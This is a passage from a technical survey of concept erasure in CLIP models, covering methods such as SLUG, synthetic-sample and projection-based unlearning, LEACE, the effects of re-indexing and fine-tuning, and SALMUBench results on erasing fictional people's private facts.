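$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{new}} + (1 - a)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

It picks the $a$ that gives the highest zero-shot accuracy on a small calibration set, a criterion that doesn't measure forgetting. At $a = 0$ the mixture is the original encoder, which can still recognise Boeings and might well score best. Any value between 0 and 1 moves the weights partway back to their values before the erasure. The result therefore depends on the calibration set, which may include retained photos but has no stated penalty for recognising the forgotten ones.

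### One layer and one gradient

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, go further and change a single layer in a single step. Their method, SLUG, uses two losses. The forget loss is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over the matched dog pairs, and the retain loss is CLIP's contrastive loss on other pairs. SLUG calculates the gradient of each loss only once, at the original weights, and gives every layer $l$ two scores:

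$$\text{Importance}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_l L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}, \qquad \text{Alignment}(l) = \cos\left(\nabla_l L_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_l L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

A layer has high importance if the gradient of the forget loss is large compared with the layer's weights. An alignment near zero means a small update to forget the dog pairs hardly affects the retained pairs.

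Suppose layer A has an importance of 0.9 and an alignment of 0.6, layer B has 0.7 and 0.05, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.2. Layer C is dropped because B is both more important and less aligned with the retained concepts. A and B both stay because A is more important and B is less aligned. The layers that remain form a Pareto front. In CLIP, this method narrows hundreds of layers to a few candidates.

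The edit moves the chosen layer in a straight line:

$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \lambda\, \nabla_l L_{\text{forget}}$$

Cai and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, but their stated objective requires a plus, because a minus would make dog photos match their captions better. SLUG chooses the step size $\lambda$ by a binary search with ten trials. After each trial, it measures accuracy on a small validation set to find a step that removes the concept without harming the rest.

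Cai and colleagues' tests with five celebrities support using both importance and alignment to choose the layer. SLUG left CLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 60.0%, almost the same as before. Accuracy fell to 21.0% when they chose the layer by importance alone, 31.1% by alignment alone, and 33.4% at random. But moving all the layers along the same gradient left ImageNet accuracy at 59.7%, so editing only one layer isn't essential for protecting general knowledge. Editing one layer did more to protect closely related concepts, with accuracy on a set of celebrity faces at 58.3% after SLUG and 53.7% after the edit to all layers. Cai and colleagues have no theory of why one layer is enough, and they don't claim that the edit removes a concept completely.

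For each celebrity, they collected between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures from LAION-400M, the public dataset used to train their CLIP models, and about 7,900 other pictures as the retain set. That is far more than most people who request a deletion could supply. However, the method takes little computation because the gradients require only one pass over these pictures.

The chosen layer can be in either encoder, and photo embeddings change only if it is in the image encoder. The application may determine which encoder to edit. Stable Diffusion uses only a text encoder from CLIP, so Cai and colleagues edit that encoder and leave the image-generating network unchanged. After they removed Elon Musk, prompts with his name produced pictures of electronic circuits. On a benchmark for image generators, an edit took 39 seconds and 0.04 gigabytes of storage. For LLaVA, a model that answers questions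 about pictures, they edit CLIP's image encoder instead.

### Working from the name of a class

Someone who wants to erase the concept "dog" from CLIP may have no dog photos, or may not be allowed to keep them. In *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, Kravets and Namboodiri (2024) need only the class name, because they use CLIP to generate the images. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise CLIP's score for "dog", until CLIP classifies the image as a dog. The image contains patterns that CLIP responds to as if they were a dog, though a person wouldn't recognize one.

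The method then adds further random noise $\varepsilon$ to this synthetic image $x$ and trains both encoders to reduce

$$\text{mean}\left(\frac{\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x) - f_{\text{img}}(x+\varepsilon)\rVert + \lVert f_{\text{txt}}(t) - f_{\text{img}}(x+\varepsilon)\rVert}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert}\right)$$

where $t$ is a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". The first distance shows how far the noise moves the image embedding. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so the technique is known as Lipschitz regularisation. If the noise is strong enough to hide the dog patterns, the encoder can bring the two embeddings together by ignoring those patterns.

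The second distance is used to train the text encoder. Small random noise can't be added to a word like "dog", so Kravets and Namboodiri pull the sentence's embedding towards that of the noisy image instead. Averaged over twelve classes, CLIP's accuracy on the target class fell from 66.9% to 4.6% with both distances, but only to 60.6% when they trained the image encoder alone.

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the synthetic dog image, its noisy copy and the sentence all have the same embedding. The image and the sentence would then have a cosine similarity of 1, so they would match better than before. The erasure therefore has to happen before the loss reaches zero, and it depends heavily on when training stops.

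Training begins with weak noise and changes only the few layers in each encoder with the largest average gradients. The method keeps checking whether CLIP still recognises the synthetic images and stops when accuracy falls below a threshold. If accuracy doesn't fall, it increases the noise and the number of layers. Accuracy on synthetic images can understate how well CLIP still recognises real ones. For one model of Dodge pickup truck, CLIP recognised none of the synthetic images at the end but still 14.3% of the real test photos.

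Their later method, in *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* (2025), uses no images, not even synthetic ones. It adapts only the text projection matrix, the last layer of the text encoder, with a low-rank update. If the matrix has 512 × 512 entries, a rank-4 update trains 4,096 parameters instead of 262,144. To protect other classes, the method uses detailed class descriptions from a language model. Because it doesn't change the image encoder, every image keeps the same embedding.

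### Projecting the concept out

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing CLIP Memories* that editing only the text side can disturb how retained classes match their images. They work on the image side instead, but still need only class names. Their method starts with null-space projection, which removes from each photo's embedding the component in the direction of the unwanted texts.

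Let the columns of a matrix $T_f$ be the text embeddings of the classes to erase. Let $U$ be an orthonormal basis of the same subspace, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that can be combined to give every column of $T_f$. For the class "dog" alone, $U$ is just the embedding of "dog". If "puppy" must go too, the second column of $U$ is the part of the "puppy" embedding at right angles to "dog", rescaled to length one. The projector is then

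$$P = I - UU^\top = I - T_f\,(T_f^\top T_f)^{-1}\,T_f^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The second form holds as long as no column of $T_f$ is a combination of the others. To erase the concept, one replaces each photo's embedding $x$ by $Px$ and rescales it to length one. CLIP's image encoder ends in a linear layer, so multiplying that layer's matrix by $P$ has the same effect.

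With one text embedding $t$, the formula becomes $Px = x - (x \cdot t)\,t$. If the dog photo has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog text, the projection subtracts 0.30 times the text vector. The remainder is at right angles to the text, so its similarity is zero. The same is true of every other photo. Because the projector is symmetric, $(Px) \cdot t = x \cdot (Pt)$, so projecting either the photo or the text gives the same score before rescaling, but projecting only the text leaves the stored photo embeddings unchanged.

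The photo's score with another class's text also falls, by $0.30\,\rho$ before rescaling, where $\rho$ is that text's similarity to the dog text. Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound for ICED, in which the harm to an unrelated query grows with the query's overlap with the erased concepts. Unlike Mishra and colleagues, Lin and colleagues first subtract the average from the embeddings, which removes some of the overlap that all texts share.

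To protect the other classes, Mishra and colleagues replace $P$ with a softer matrix $W$, which minimises

$$\lVert W - I \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W T_f \rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert W T_r - T_r \rVert^2$$

The columns of $T_r$ are the text embeddings of the classes to keep, and each squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The first term keeps $W$ close to changing nothing, the second shrinks the unwanted texts and the third holds the retained texts in place. Setting the derivative to zero gives a direct solution:

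$$W = (I + \mu T_r T_r^\top)\,(I + \lambda T_f T_f^\top + \mu T_r T_r^\top)^{-1}$$

With $\mu = 0$ and a very large $\lambda$, $W$ approaches $P$. Take the dog and cat photos from the batch of three, with "a dog on grass" as the text to erase and "a cat on a sofa" as the only text to keep, and suppose that the two texts have a similarity of 0.8. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\mu = 1$, the scores after rescaling are:

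| Photo and text | Before | With $P$ | With $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, dog text | 0.30 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Dog photo, cat text | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Cat photo, dog text | 0.22 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cat photo, cat text | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The softer matrix preserves more of the match between the cat photo and its text, but leaves the cat photo with some similarity to the dog text. This happens because the objective constrains how $W$ changes texts, whereas Mishra and colleagues apply $W$ to photos. To keep the cat text near its old position, $W$ adds some of the dog direction back to any input containing the part of the cat text that differs from the dog text.

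In this example, CLIP still labels the dog photo correctly with either matrix. The photo's score with the dog text drops to about zero, but its score with the cat text becomes negative, so "dog" still scores higher. With $P$, this happens whenever the similarity between the two texts is greater than the ratio of the photo's original cat score to its original dog score, here 0.20 to 0.30. Adding a third text could change the result. For example, a text about grass that originally scored 0.22 with the photo and had a similarity of 0.6 with the dog text would score 0.04 after the projection, the highest of the three.

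Low zero-shot accuracy after a projection therefore depends partly on the other classes available. Mishra and colleagues tested $W$ on eight datasets, each with at least 40 retained classes, and accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to between 0% and 9.3%. They also report a "membership inference" score. That term normally refers to testing whether particular examples were in the training data, but their formula uses only changes in accuracy and does not test this.

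Erasing 48 dog breeds lowered accuracy on the 72 retained breeds from 60.2% to 42.5% without the retention term, and to 50.3% with it. But the term requires a list of the classes to keep, and CLIP recognises far more concepts than anyone can list. The only protection for an unlisted class is the general pressure on $W$ to stay close to the identity.

### Data, cost and the image side

| Method | Data needed | What changes | Do photo embeddings change? | Computation |
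|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Labelled photos to forget and to keep | Individual weights in the model | Yes | Gradients from one pass over the data |
| Subgroup forgetting | Photos of the subgroup and of similar ones, plus a calibration set | Selected layers of the image encoder | Yes | Two rounds of training, then a search for the best mixture |
| SLUG | Captioned photos to forget and to keep, plus a validation set | One layer | Only if the layer is in the image encoder | One pass over the data, then ten trials of the step size |
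| Synthetic samples | The class name | A growing number of layers in both encoders | Yes | Repeated rounds of training |
| Text projection | Class names and generated descriptions | The last layer of the text encoder | No | Training of a small matrix |
| Projection with $P$ or $W$ | Class names, for $W$ also those of retained classes | The last layer of the image encoder | Yes | One matrix formula |

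Class names are easy to get, but they are useful only if the text embedding represents the photos well. It would represent them poorly for a private person whose name CLIP doesn't connect with a face, or for Boeings that share the label "airplane" with other aircraft, so someone has to collect photos in these cases.

The photo embeddings can also change very little. Suppose two dog photos have a similarity of 0.80 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog text. After projection with $P$, each photo's similarity to the text is zero, but their similarity to each other is still 0.78.

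## What can be derived about re-indexing and fine-tuning

An edit to an encoder affects search results only if it changes the vectors that the search engine compares. Algebra can therefore answer part of the re-indexing question without an experiment. It can also show how further training restores an erased direction, but not how quickly. The derivations below use invented numbers, except where a named paper supplies a measurement.

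### Old and new vectors in one search

Either side of a search, the query or the index, can come from the old encoder or the new one. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, write the accuracy of a search as $M(\phi_q, \phi_g)$, where $\phi_q$ encodes the query and $\phi_g$ the gallery. Write $T$ and $I$ for the old text and image embeddings, and $T^*$ and $I^*$ for the new ones. A text search then computes these scores:

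| Encoder edited | Old query, old index | New query, old index | Old query, new index | New query, new index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | $T \cdot I$ | $T^* \cdot I$ | $T \cdot I$ | $T^* \cdot I$ |
| Image only | $T \cdot I$ | $T \cdot I$ | $T \cdot I^*$ | $T \cdot I^*$ |
| Both | $T \cdot I$ | $T^* \cdot I$ | $T \cdot I^*$ | $T^* \cdot I^*$ |

New queries are run against the old index until re-indexing is finished. Old queries are run against the new index if the company re-indexes before it updates the search box, or if somebody obtains the new index and searches it with the original encoder. Anyone can download the original encoder for OpenAI's CLIP.

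After a text-only edit, re-indexing the images produces the same vectors as before, so it neither restores dogs to the search results nor removes them from the index. A query from the old text encoder still finds every dog, and so does a search by photo. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) edits CLIP this way, projecting directions such as gender out of the text embeddings and leaving the image embeddings unchanged.

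Editing only the image encoder does not affect text searches of stored photos until the company re-encodes them. Photos uploaded after the update get vectors from the edited encoder, so at first the erasure covers only new photos. Searches by photo change immediately because the edited encoder processes the query photo, but they compare its new vector with the old vectors of stored photos.

Re-indexing normally requires the original photos. If the edit is a projection $P$ in the last layer, the company can instead multiply each stored vector by $P$ and rescale it to length one. This gives the same vector as running the photo through the edited encoder, even if the stored vector already had length one.

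### When projecting the query is enough

Because a projector $P$ is symmetric, projecting the photo or the text gives the same score before rescaling. Projecting both gives that score too, because applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once. For a query $q$ and a stored vector $g$,

$$(Pq)\cdot g = q \cdot (Pg) = (Pq)\cdot(Pg).$$

Without rescaling, a company whose encoders both contain $P$ would get the full effect as soon as it updated the query encoder, and re-indexing would change nothing.

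With other matrices, the score can depend on whether one side or both are edited. With $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the softer matrix $W$ of Mishra and colleagues halves a vector's component along the dog text. Editing one side therefore halves that component's contribution to the score, and editing both quarters it. Chuang and colleagues multiply their projector by a second matrix that brings prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" closer together. The product is generally not a projector, so the score again depends on which sides are edited.

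### How rescaling brings a photo back

CLIP rescales embeddings to length one, which breaks the equality. In a three-dimensional example, the first dimension stands for dogs, the second for beaches and the third for people. The erased direction is $(1, 0, 0)$. The query "dog on a beach" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Image A, a dog on a beach, is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and image B, people on a beach, is $(0, 0.7, 0.714)$.

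Projecting the query gives $(0, 0.8, 0)$, or $(0, 1, 0)$ after rescaling. Projecting A gives $(0, 0.6, 0)$, which also becomes $(0, 1, 0)$. B has no dog component and stays the same.

| | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Old query | A 0.96, B 0.56 | A 0.80, B 0.56 |
| New query | A 0.60, B 0.70 | A 1.00, B 0.70 |

With the new query, B ranks first on the old index and A ranks first after re-indexing. The dog photo returns to the top of the results only because of its beach. Its new vector is the one an empty beach would have, so nothing in it indicates a dog. A photo of a dog among people, $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, scores 0 with the new query on either index.

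If the company promised that dog photos would not appear, photo A's appearance after re-indexing breaks that promise. It is consistent with a promise that the encoder doesn't recognise dogs, since an encoder that had never seen a dog could also match the photo to the query by its beach.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the photo's embedding the projection removes. If the embedding has a component $\rho$ along a single erased direction, the projection leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, a formula that *Hidden not Deleted* also uses. Rescaling divides the photo's score by that length. For A, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the score grows by two thirds. For a CLIP photo with a similarity of 0.30 to the dog text, it grows by only 4.8%. Re-indexing would then move the photo past only those competitors that were slightly ahead, though a collection of ten million photos may hold many of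 them.

Directions taken from images can have a larger effect. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the class's average embedding as the direction when only the encoder is available. If dog photos have a similarity of 0.80 to one another, each has a component of about 0.89 along their average, and rescaling after removing that component multiplies the photo's remaining score by 2.2. For a cat photo with a similarity of 0.60 to the dog photos, rescaling would multiply the remaining score by only 1.35. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead removes the difference between the averages of the forget and retain groups from CLIP's image embeddings and rescales them. It reports a cosine of 0.929 between the two averages, so a photo at the forget group's average would lose very little length, and rescaling would raise its remaining score by about 2%.

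A company can avoid the reordering by storing the projected photos without rescaling them. In the example, A would then keep its score of 0.60 and stay below B.

### Re-indexing after a trained erasure

No such identity holds when a concept is erased by training the encoder, so re-indexing may help or harm the erasure. CLIPErase lowers the similarity between new photo embeddings and new caption embeddings, but its forgetting loss doesn't compare new embeddings with old ones. If the embeddings of a dog photo and its caption start out pointing the same way and training turns each by 45 degrees in opposite directions, their similarity falls to 0. The new caption embedding still has a similarity of 0.71 with the old photo embedding, so dogs would stay in the search results until the company re-indexed.

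Re-indexing could have the opposite effect with Safe-CLIP. Suppose its redirection worked perfectly, so that the dog photo and its caption took over the old positions of the cat photo and "a cat on grass". Suppose also that the old vectors of the dog and cat photos had similarities of 0.24 and 0.28 with "a cat on grass". On the old index, a search with the dog caption would rank the cat photo first. Re-indexing would raise the dog photo's score to 0.28, tying it with the cat photo.

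### Training the layer that holds the projection

The effect of fine-tuning depends on whether $P$ is part of the trainable weights. CLIP's image encoder ends in a matrix $A$ that maps the earlier layers' feature vector $h$ to the embedding $Ah$, which is then rescaled. In CLIP-ViT-B/32, $h$ has 768 entries and the embedding has 512. Merging the projection into this layer replaces $A$ with $PA$ and leaves $h$ unchanged.

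For one erased direction $u$ of length one, the edit removes very little:

$$A = PA + u\,(A^\top u)^\top$$

The missing part consists of the known direction $u$ and the vector $A^\top u$, which has 768 entries, compared with 393,216 in $A$. Anyone with a copy of the original encoder can add this part back exactly, and others can learn it from photos with and without dogs.

Ordinary fine-tuning can begin to restore it in one step. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to photo $i$'s output from this layer, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of gradient descent, the layer's weights along the erased direction are

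$$u^\top A_{\text{new}} = -\eta \sum_i (u \cdot \delta_i)\, h_i^\top.$$

They stay at zero only if the sum vanishes. For the photo's half of the contrastive loss, $-u\cdot\delta_i$ is a positive multiple of

$$c_i = u \cdot t_i - \sum_k p_{ik}\,(u \cdot t_k),$$

where $t_k$ is the embedding of caption $k$ and $p_{ik}$ the probability that the model gives to that caption for photo $i$. A photo moves towards $u$ if its own caption is closer to the erased text than the model's weighted average of captions is.

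In this version of the dog and cat example, only the image encoder is edited, the erased text is "a dog on grass", and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8. After projection, the dog photo scores 0 with its own caption and −0.04 with the cat caption. At $\tau = 0.1$, its probabilities for the two captions are 0.60 and 0.40, so $c = 1 - (0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.8) = 0.08$. The same calculation gives −0.05 for the cat photo. The first fine-tuning step pushes the dog photo towards the erased direction and the cat photo away from it, and the caption's half of the loss pushes each photo in the same direction as the image's half.

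The new data doesn't have to contain dogs. In a batch of cats and pizzas, the cat captions are closer to the dog text than the pizza captions are, so training pushes cat photos towards $u$ and pizza photos away from it. Dog photos share more features with cats than with pizzas, so they move towards $u$ too. How far they move depends on the data and the learning rate.

If both encoders contain $P$, every caption's component along $u$ is zero, so every $c_i$ is zero and the image encoder gets no gradient along $u$. The text encoder gets none either, because the photos also have no component along $u$. Plain gradient descent on the contrastive loss therefore never restores the direction in either encoder's last layer.

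The optimiser Adam can reintroduce a component along the erased direction $u$, because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. In two dimensions, let $u$ point along $(1, 2)$ and let the gradient be $(2, -1)$, at right angles to $u$. Adam's first step has the same size in both entries, so it follows $(1, -1)$, which has a component along $u$. Once both encoders have a component along $u$, each produces a gradient along $u$ for the other. Training a new classifier together with the image encoder can also reintroduce a component along $u$, since the classifier's initial weights will usually have one.

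### Keeping the projection as a fixed layer

A developer can instead leave $A$ unedited and apply $P$ after it, as a layer that training never changes. Le and colleagues propose a version of this, POUR-P, which leaves the encoder's own features unchanged. They contrast it with POUR-D, which trains a copy of the encoder to produce the projected features on the forget set. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) likewise trains the last layers with a loss that penalises any component along the erased direction, to avoid "mere output masking". Neither loss constrains somebody else's later training, but a fixed layer does unless that person deletes it.

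If $P$ stays fixed, no output has a component along $u$. A linear layer's gradient lies in the span of its inputs, so a classifier trained on these outputs can't learn to use that direction. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses the same property of gradients to protect retained classes.

The concept can still return in another direction. Choose a direction $w$ of length one at right angles to $u$, and let training change $A$ to $A + w a^\top$. The output becomes

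$$P(A + w a^\top)h = PAh + (a \cdot h)\,w.$$

With $a = A^\top u$, the added term $a\cdot h$ is the photo's original, unscaled score with the dog text, now stored along $w$. If the text encoder also learns to place "dog" along $w$, text search can find dogs again. This works because the earlier layers still separate dogs from other things. If they didn't, training would have to build those features first. The algebra proves only that such a solution exists, and training may not find it.

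### What LEACE guarantees

The strongest theorem about linear erasure comes from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). Let $X$ be the embedding of a random photo and $Z$ its label, dog or no dog. $X$ "linearly guards" $Z$ if no linear classifier predicts the label better than a constant guess, whatever convex loss one uses. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average embedding of dog photos equals the average of all other photos. For an edit $r(x) = Mx + b$, the condition is

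$$M\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0,$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between embedding and label. With two classes, it points along the difference between the two averages. The theorem requires only that the embeddings have a finite average and that both labels occur.

One half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means a linear classifier's average loss on dog photos can't be lower than its loss at the average dog embedding. The same is true of the other photos and their average embedding. If the two average embeddings are equal, the classifier does no better than it would if every photo had that embedding, in which case a constant guess is optimal.

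Many matrices $M$ meet the condition. LEACE picks the one that changes the embeddings least on average:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \text{mean}(X))$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings (assumed invertible), and $\Pi$ projects onto the direction of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$. The resulting matrix is usually not symmetric, so even before rescaling, editing only the query gives different scores from editing both sides.

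Projecting out the dog text generally fails the condition, because the text need not point along the difference between the averages. For example, if the average dog and cat embeddings have a cosine of 0.929, the figure from *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, they lie 0.38 apart after rescaling to length one. If their similarities to the dog text are 0.30 and 0.22, removing that text removes only about 5% of the squared distance between them, and a linear probe can use the rest. Orthogonal projection erases a concept fully only if all information about it lies in the removed subspace, an assumption that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) states.

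Rescaling embeddings to unit length can also undo LEACE's guarantee. Suppose that after LEACE all dog photos lie at $(0.3, 0.4)$, while half of the other photos lie at $(0.6, 0)$ and half at $(0, 0.8)$. Both groups average $(0.3, 0.4)$, as the theorem requires. After rescaling, the dog photos are at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the others are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Adding the two entries now gives 1.4 for every dog photo and 1 for every other photo, so a linear classifier can separate them.

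The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and to the averages of the data used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both limits by applying LEACE to frozen embeddings of celebrity faces from CLIP and three other image encoders. The embeddings were not rescaled, and CLIP's were taken from before the final projection. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random photo with an attribute above a random photo without it, so 0.5 means guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new people, the four encoders' average scores ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 with a linear probe and from 0.863 to 0.903 with a small neural network.

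He and colleagues also prove that a concept can remain readable within part of a collection even when items with and without it have equal averages over the whole collection. Suppose 80% of dog photos show grass but only 20% of other photos do, and a linear score is 1 with grass and 0 without. The score averages 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for the rest. To equalise these averages while keeping the gap between grass and no grass, the edit has to lower every dog photo's score by 0.6 relative to the others. Among photos with grass, dogs then score 0.4 and the others 1. Someone who first narrows the collection to photos with grass can therefore pick out the dogs with a linear classifier.

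Further training invalidates the theorem's premise. If training changes the covariance from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $\Sigma_{XZ} + \Delta$ and the old matrix $M$ stays in place, then

$$M(\Sigma_{XZ} + \Delta) = M\Delta,$$

which is zero only if the whole change lies in directions that $M$ removes. Storing the dog score along $w$ produces a change that $M$ generally doesn't remove. The developer could fit LEACE again after each round of training, given labelled dog photos. This would block linear traces in the fitting data, but Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training would "circumvent" such a constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

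### Speed, scale and nonlinear layers

A nonzero gradient means that fine-tuning can restore an erased direction, but it doesn't determine how many steps that takes. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, trained networks on image data from which they had erased information about the classes. Linear erasure with LEACE consistently slowed learning. Removing quadratic information as well slowed it in some settings and sped it up in others. An erased CLIP may relearn a concept faster than these results suggest, because its earlier layers may already separate it.

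Further training can also weaken the information that erasure left behind. *Hidden not Deleted* shows this in a network with 16 inputs and four hidden units, trained to suppress one output. With the encoder fixed, restoring a single number recovered much of the network's lost ability to detect the feature. When the encoder was trained at the same rate as the rest of the network, a linear probe's AUROC for the hidden feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other outputs could also weaken the feature, although more flexible predictors still detected traces of it.

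The calculations for CLIP treat the features $h$ as fixed and follow one step on two photos, whereas real fine-tuning may change every layer over thousands of batches. The change in $h$ then depends on attention and other nonlinear operations, for which the projector formulas do not hold. The algebra also cannot predict how quickly a clean reference model would learn dogs from the same data, and relearning is defined by comparison with that speed.

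## What erasure does to retrieval: controlled tests just after removal

Four papers measure what a search returns after a concept is erased from CLIP and before any further training. In each, the edited encoders produce both the query vectors and the stored vectors, so the results describe a collection that has already been re-indexed. They don't cover the period before re-indexing, when queries from the edited encoders run against vectors from the original ones.

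### Private facts and a clean model

Only Selvas-Sala and colleagues have a clean reference model. They built SALMUBench around fictional people. Starting from 1,000 computer-generated faces, they used an image generator to make about 100 pictures of each person in different places and poses. After they removed faulty and inconsistent pictures, 774 people remained. Face-recognition software gave pictures of the same person an average similarity of 0.66 and pictures of different people 0.10. They gave each person a name, city, job, blood type, phone number, email address and bank account number. For each picture, a language model wrote a caption stating one of these facts, which made about 60,000 image-caption pairs.

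Selvas-Sala and colleagues then trained two CLIP models from scratch. The clean model learned from about 400 million pairs without the private facts, and the compromised model learned from the same pairs plus the 60,000. The two models label ImageNet photos with similar accuracy, 63.3% and 63.8%.

The forget set has 30,468 pairs. It covers all the facts about 25% of the 774 people and half the facts about another 50%. The remaining sensitive pairs are not used for erasure, so they can be used to test whether a method also damages other facts about the same people or facts about other people.

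In the main test, the model receives a photo from the forget set and ranks 2,001 captions, one of which is correct. The score is one divided by the correct caption's rank, averaged over all photos. For example, a photo whose correct caption ranks fourth scores 0.25. The compromised model scores 0.236 and the clean model 0.001.

Ranking the captions at random would give about 0.004, so the clean model does worse than chance, probably because some of the wrong captions are ordinary picture descriptions, which match a portrait better than a sentence about a bank account does. If half of the captions were picture descriptions and all ranked above the correct one, the score would be about 0.0007. The retrieval score therefore can't fall much below the clean model's, and a method that erases too much scores about the same as one that erases the right amount. The benchmark needs its other measures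 to tell them apart.

Selvas-Sala and colleagues tested nine methods:

- "Generic captions" trains on the sensitive photos with harmless descriptions.
- "Shuffled captions" trains on them with each other's captions.
- "Direct minimisation" lowers the similarity of the sensitive pairs and does nothing else.
- "Negative gradient" is gradient ascent.
- "Fine-tuning" continues ordinary training on 80,000 retained pairs.
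- Descent to Delete adds random noise to the weights.
- VLUnlearn, DELETE and CLIPErase combine a forgetting loss with losses that protect other knowledge.

The table gives their results after training on five times as many pairs as there are in the forget set (Descent to Delete has no such budget). The three middle columns are average cosine similarities between photos and their sensitive captions.

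| Model or method | Retrieval score | Forget set | Other facts, same people | Other people | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Compromised model | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Generic captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 54.8% |
| Direct minimisation | 0.001 | −0.429 | −0.425 | −0.420 | 61.5% |
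| Negative gradient | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 63.8% |
| Descent to Delete | 0.008 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 64.4% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| DELETE | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 63.2% |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

### Erasing more than the model had learned

CLIPErase matches the clean model's retrieval score and hardly changes ImageNet accuracy, so it does almost perfectly by the two usual measures. But its average similarity on the forget set is 0.023, compared with 0.142 for the clean model.

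The clean model was not trained on these people or their phone numbers, but it still gives the pairs some similarity because a portrait and a sentence about a named person have something in common. An encoder that scores the pairs far lower has lost some of this general knowledge along with the private fact. Detecting this over-erasure requires a clean model for comparison, because without one a score of 0.023 looks better than 0.142.

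CLIPErase also weakens the match between photos and harmless descriptions. For people whose private facts are in the sensitive data, the average similarity between photos and ordinary captions falls from 0.305 in the compromised model to 0.225 after erasure.

In another test, the model must pick the person's name from the roughly 580 names in the forget set. Guessing would succeed 0.17% of the time. The clean model succeeds 1.1% of the time, probably because it can rule out many names that don't fit the face's apparent gender and ethnicity. CLIPErase and DELETE score 0.0%. An encoder that picks the right name less often than chance still has information about which name is right. If it consistently ranked the right name near the bottom, somebody could use that to narrow down the candidates.

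Selvas-Sala and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones by their similarity alone. The classifier can use unusually low scores as well as high ones, so it would detect an association that an encoder had merely reversed. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the classifier reaches 95.1% for the compromised model, 60.2% for the clean one and 55.0% after CLIPErase. The low similarity scores after CLIPErase therefore show that a caption is of the sensitive kind, but give little information about which fact belongs to which face.

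This classifier's results also show why a drop in average similarity is poor evidence of forgetting. Direct minimisation, with a fifth of the training used for the results in the table, lowered average similarity from 0.322 to 0.262. The classifier still separated true pairs from shuffled ones with 94.8% accuracy, because the similarity scores of both had fallen together.

In the benchmark's version of CLIPErase, Selvas-Sala and colleagues wrote the losses as squared errors, so the forgetting loss moves matched pairs toward a target similarity, whereas the original pushes them apart without limit. The similarity was 0.023 in the table and 0.019 after four times as much training, which suggests that the target is zero. A target of about 0.14 would have been closer to the clean model.

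A developer could estimate this target without training a clean model. Selvas-Sala and colleagues ran the same tests on a public CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which did not include the invented people. The sensitive pairs had an average similarity of 0.149 in that model. No such substitute exists for dogs, because every public CLIP model was trained on many images of them.

### Every method forgot the kind of caption

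In all nine rows, the similarity for the forget set is within 0.01 of the similarity for the held-out sensitive pairs. Each method weakened the link between portraits and sentences about private details in general, not just for the people chosen for erasure. The effect was smallest with generic captions and largest with direct minimisation.

Selvas-Sala and colleagues class this spread as collateral damage, which is right for their purpose, because a company that deletes one customer's phone number doesn't want its model to lose everyone else's job title. SALMUBench measures something close to what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Someone who erases dogs wants what they call unlearning, and an erasure that didn't spread to other dog photos would be useless. CLIPErase's spread would be an advantage for that purpose, provided that it stopped before cats and horses. SALMUBench doesn't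 test for that boundary, since its captions about people have no near neighbours comparable to cats.

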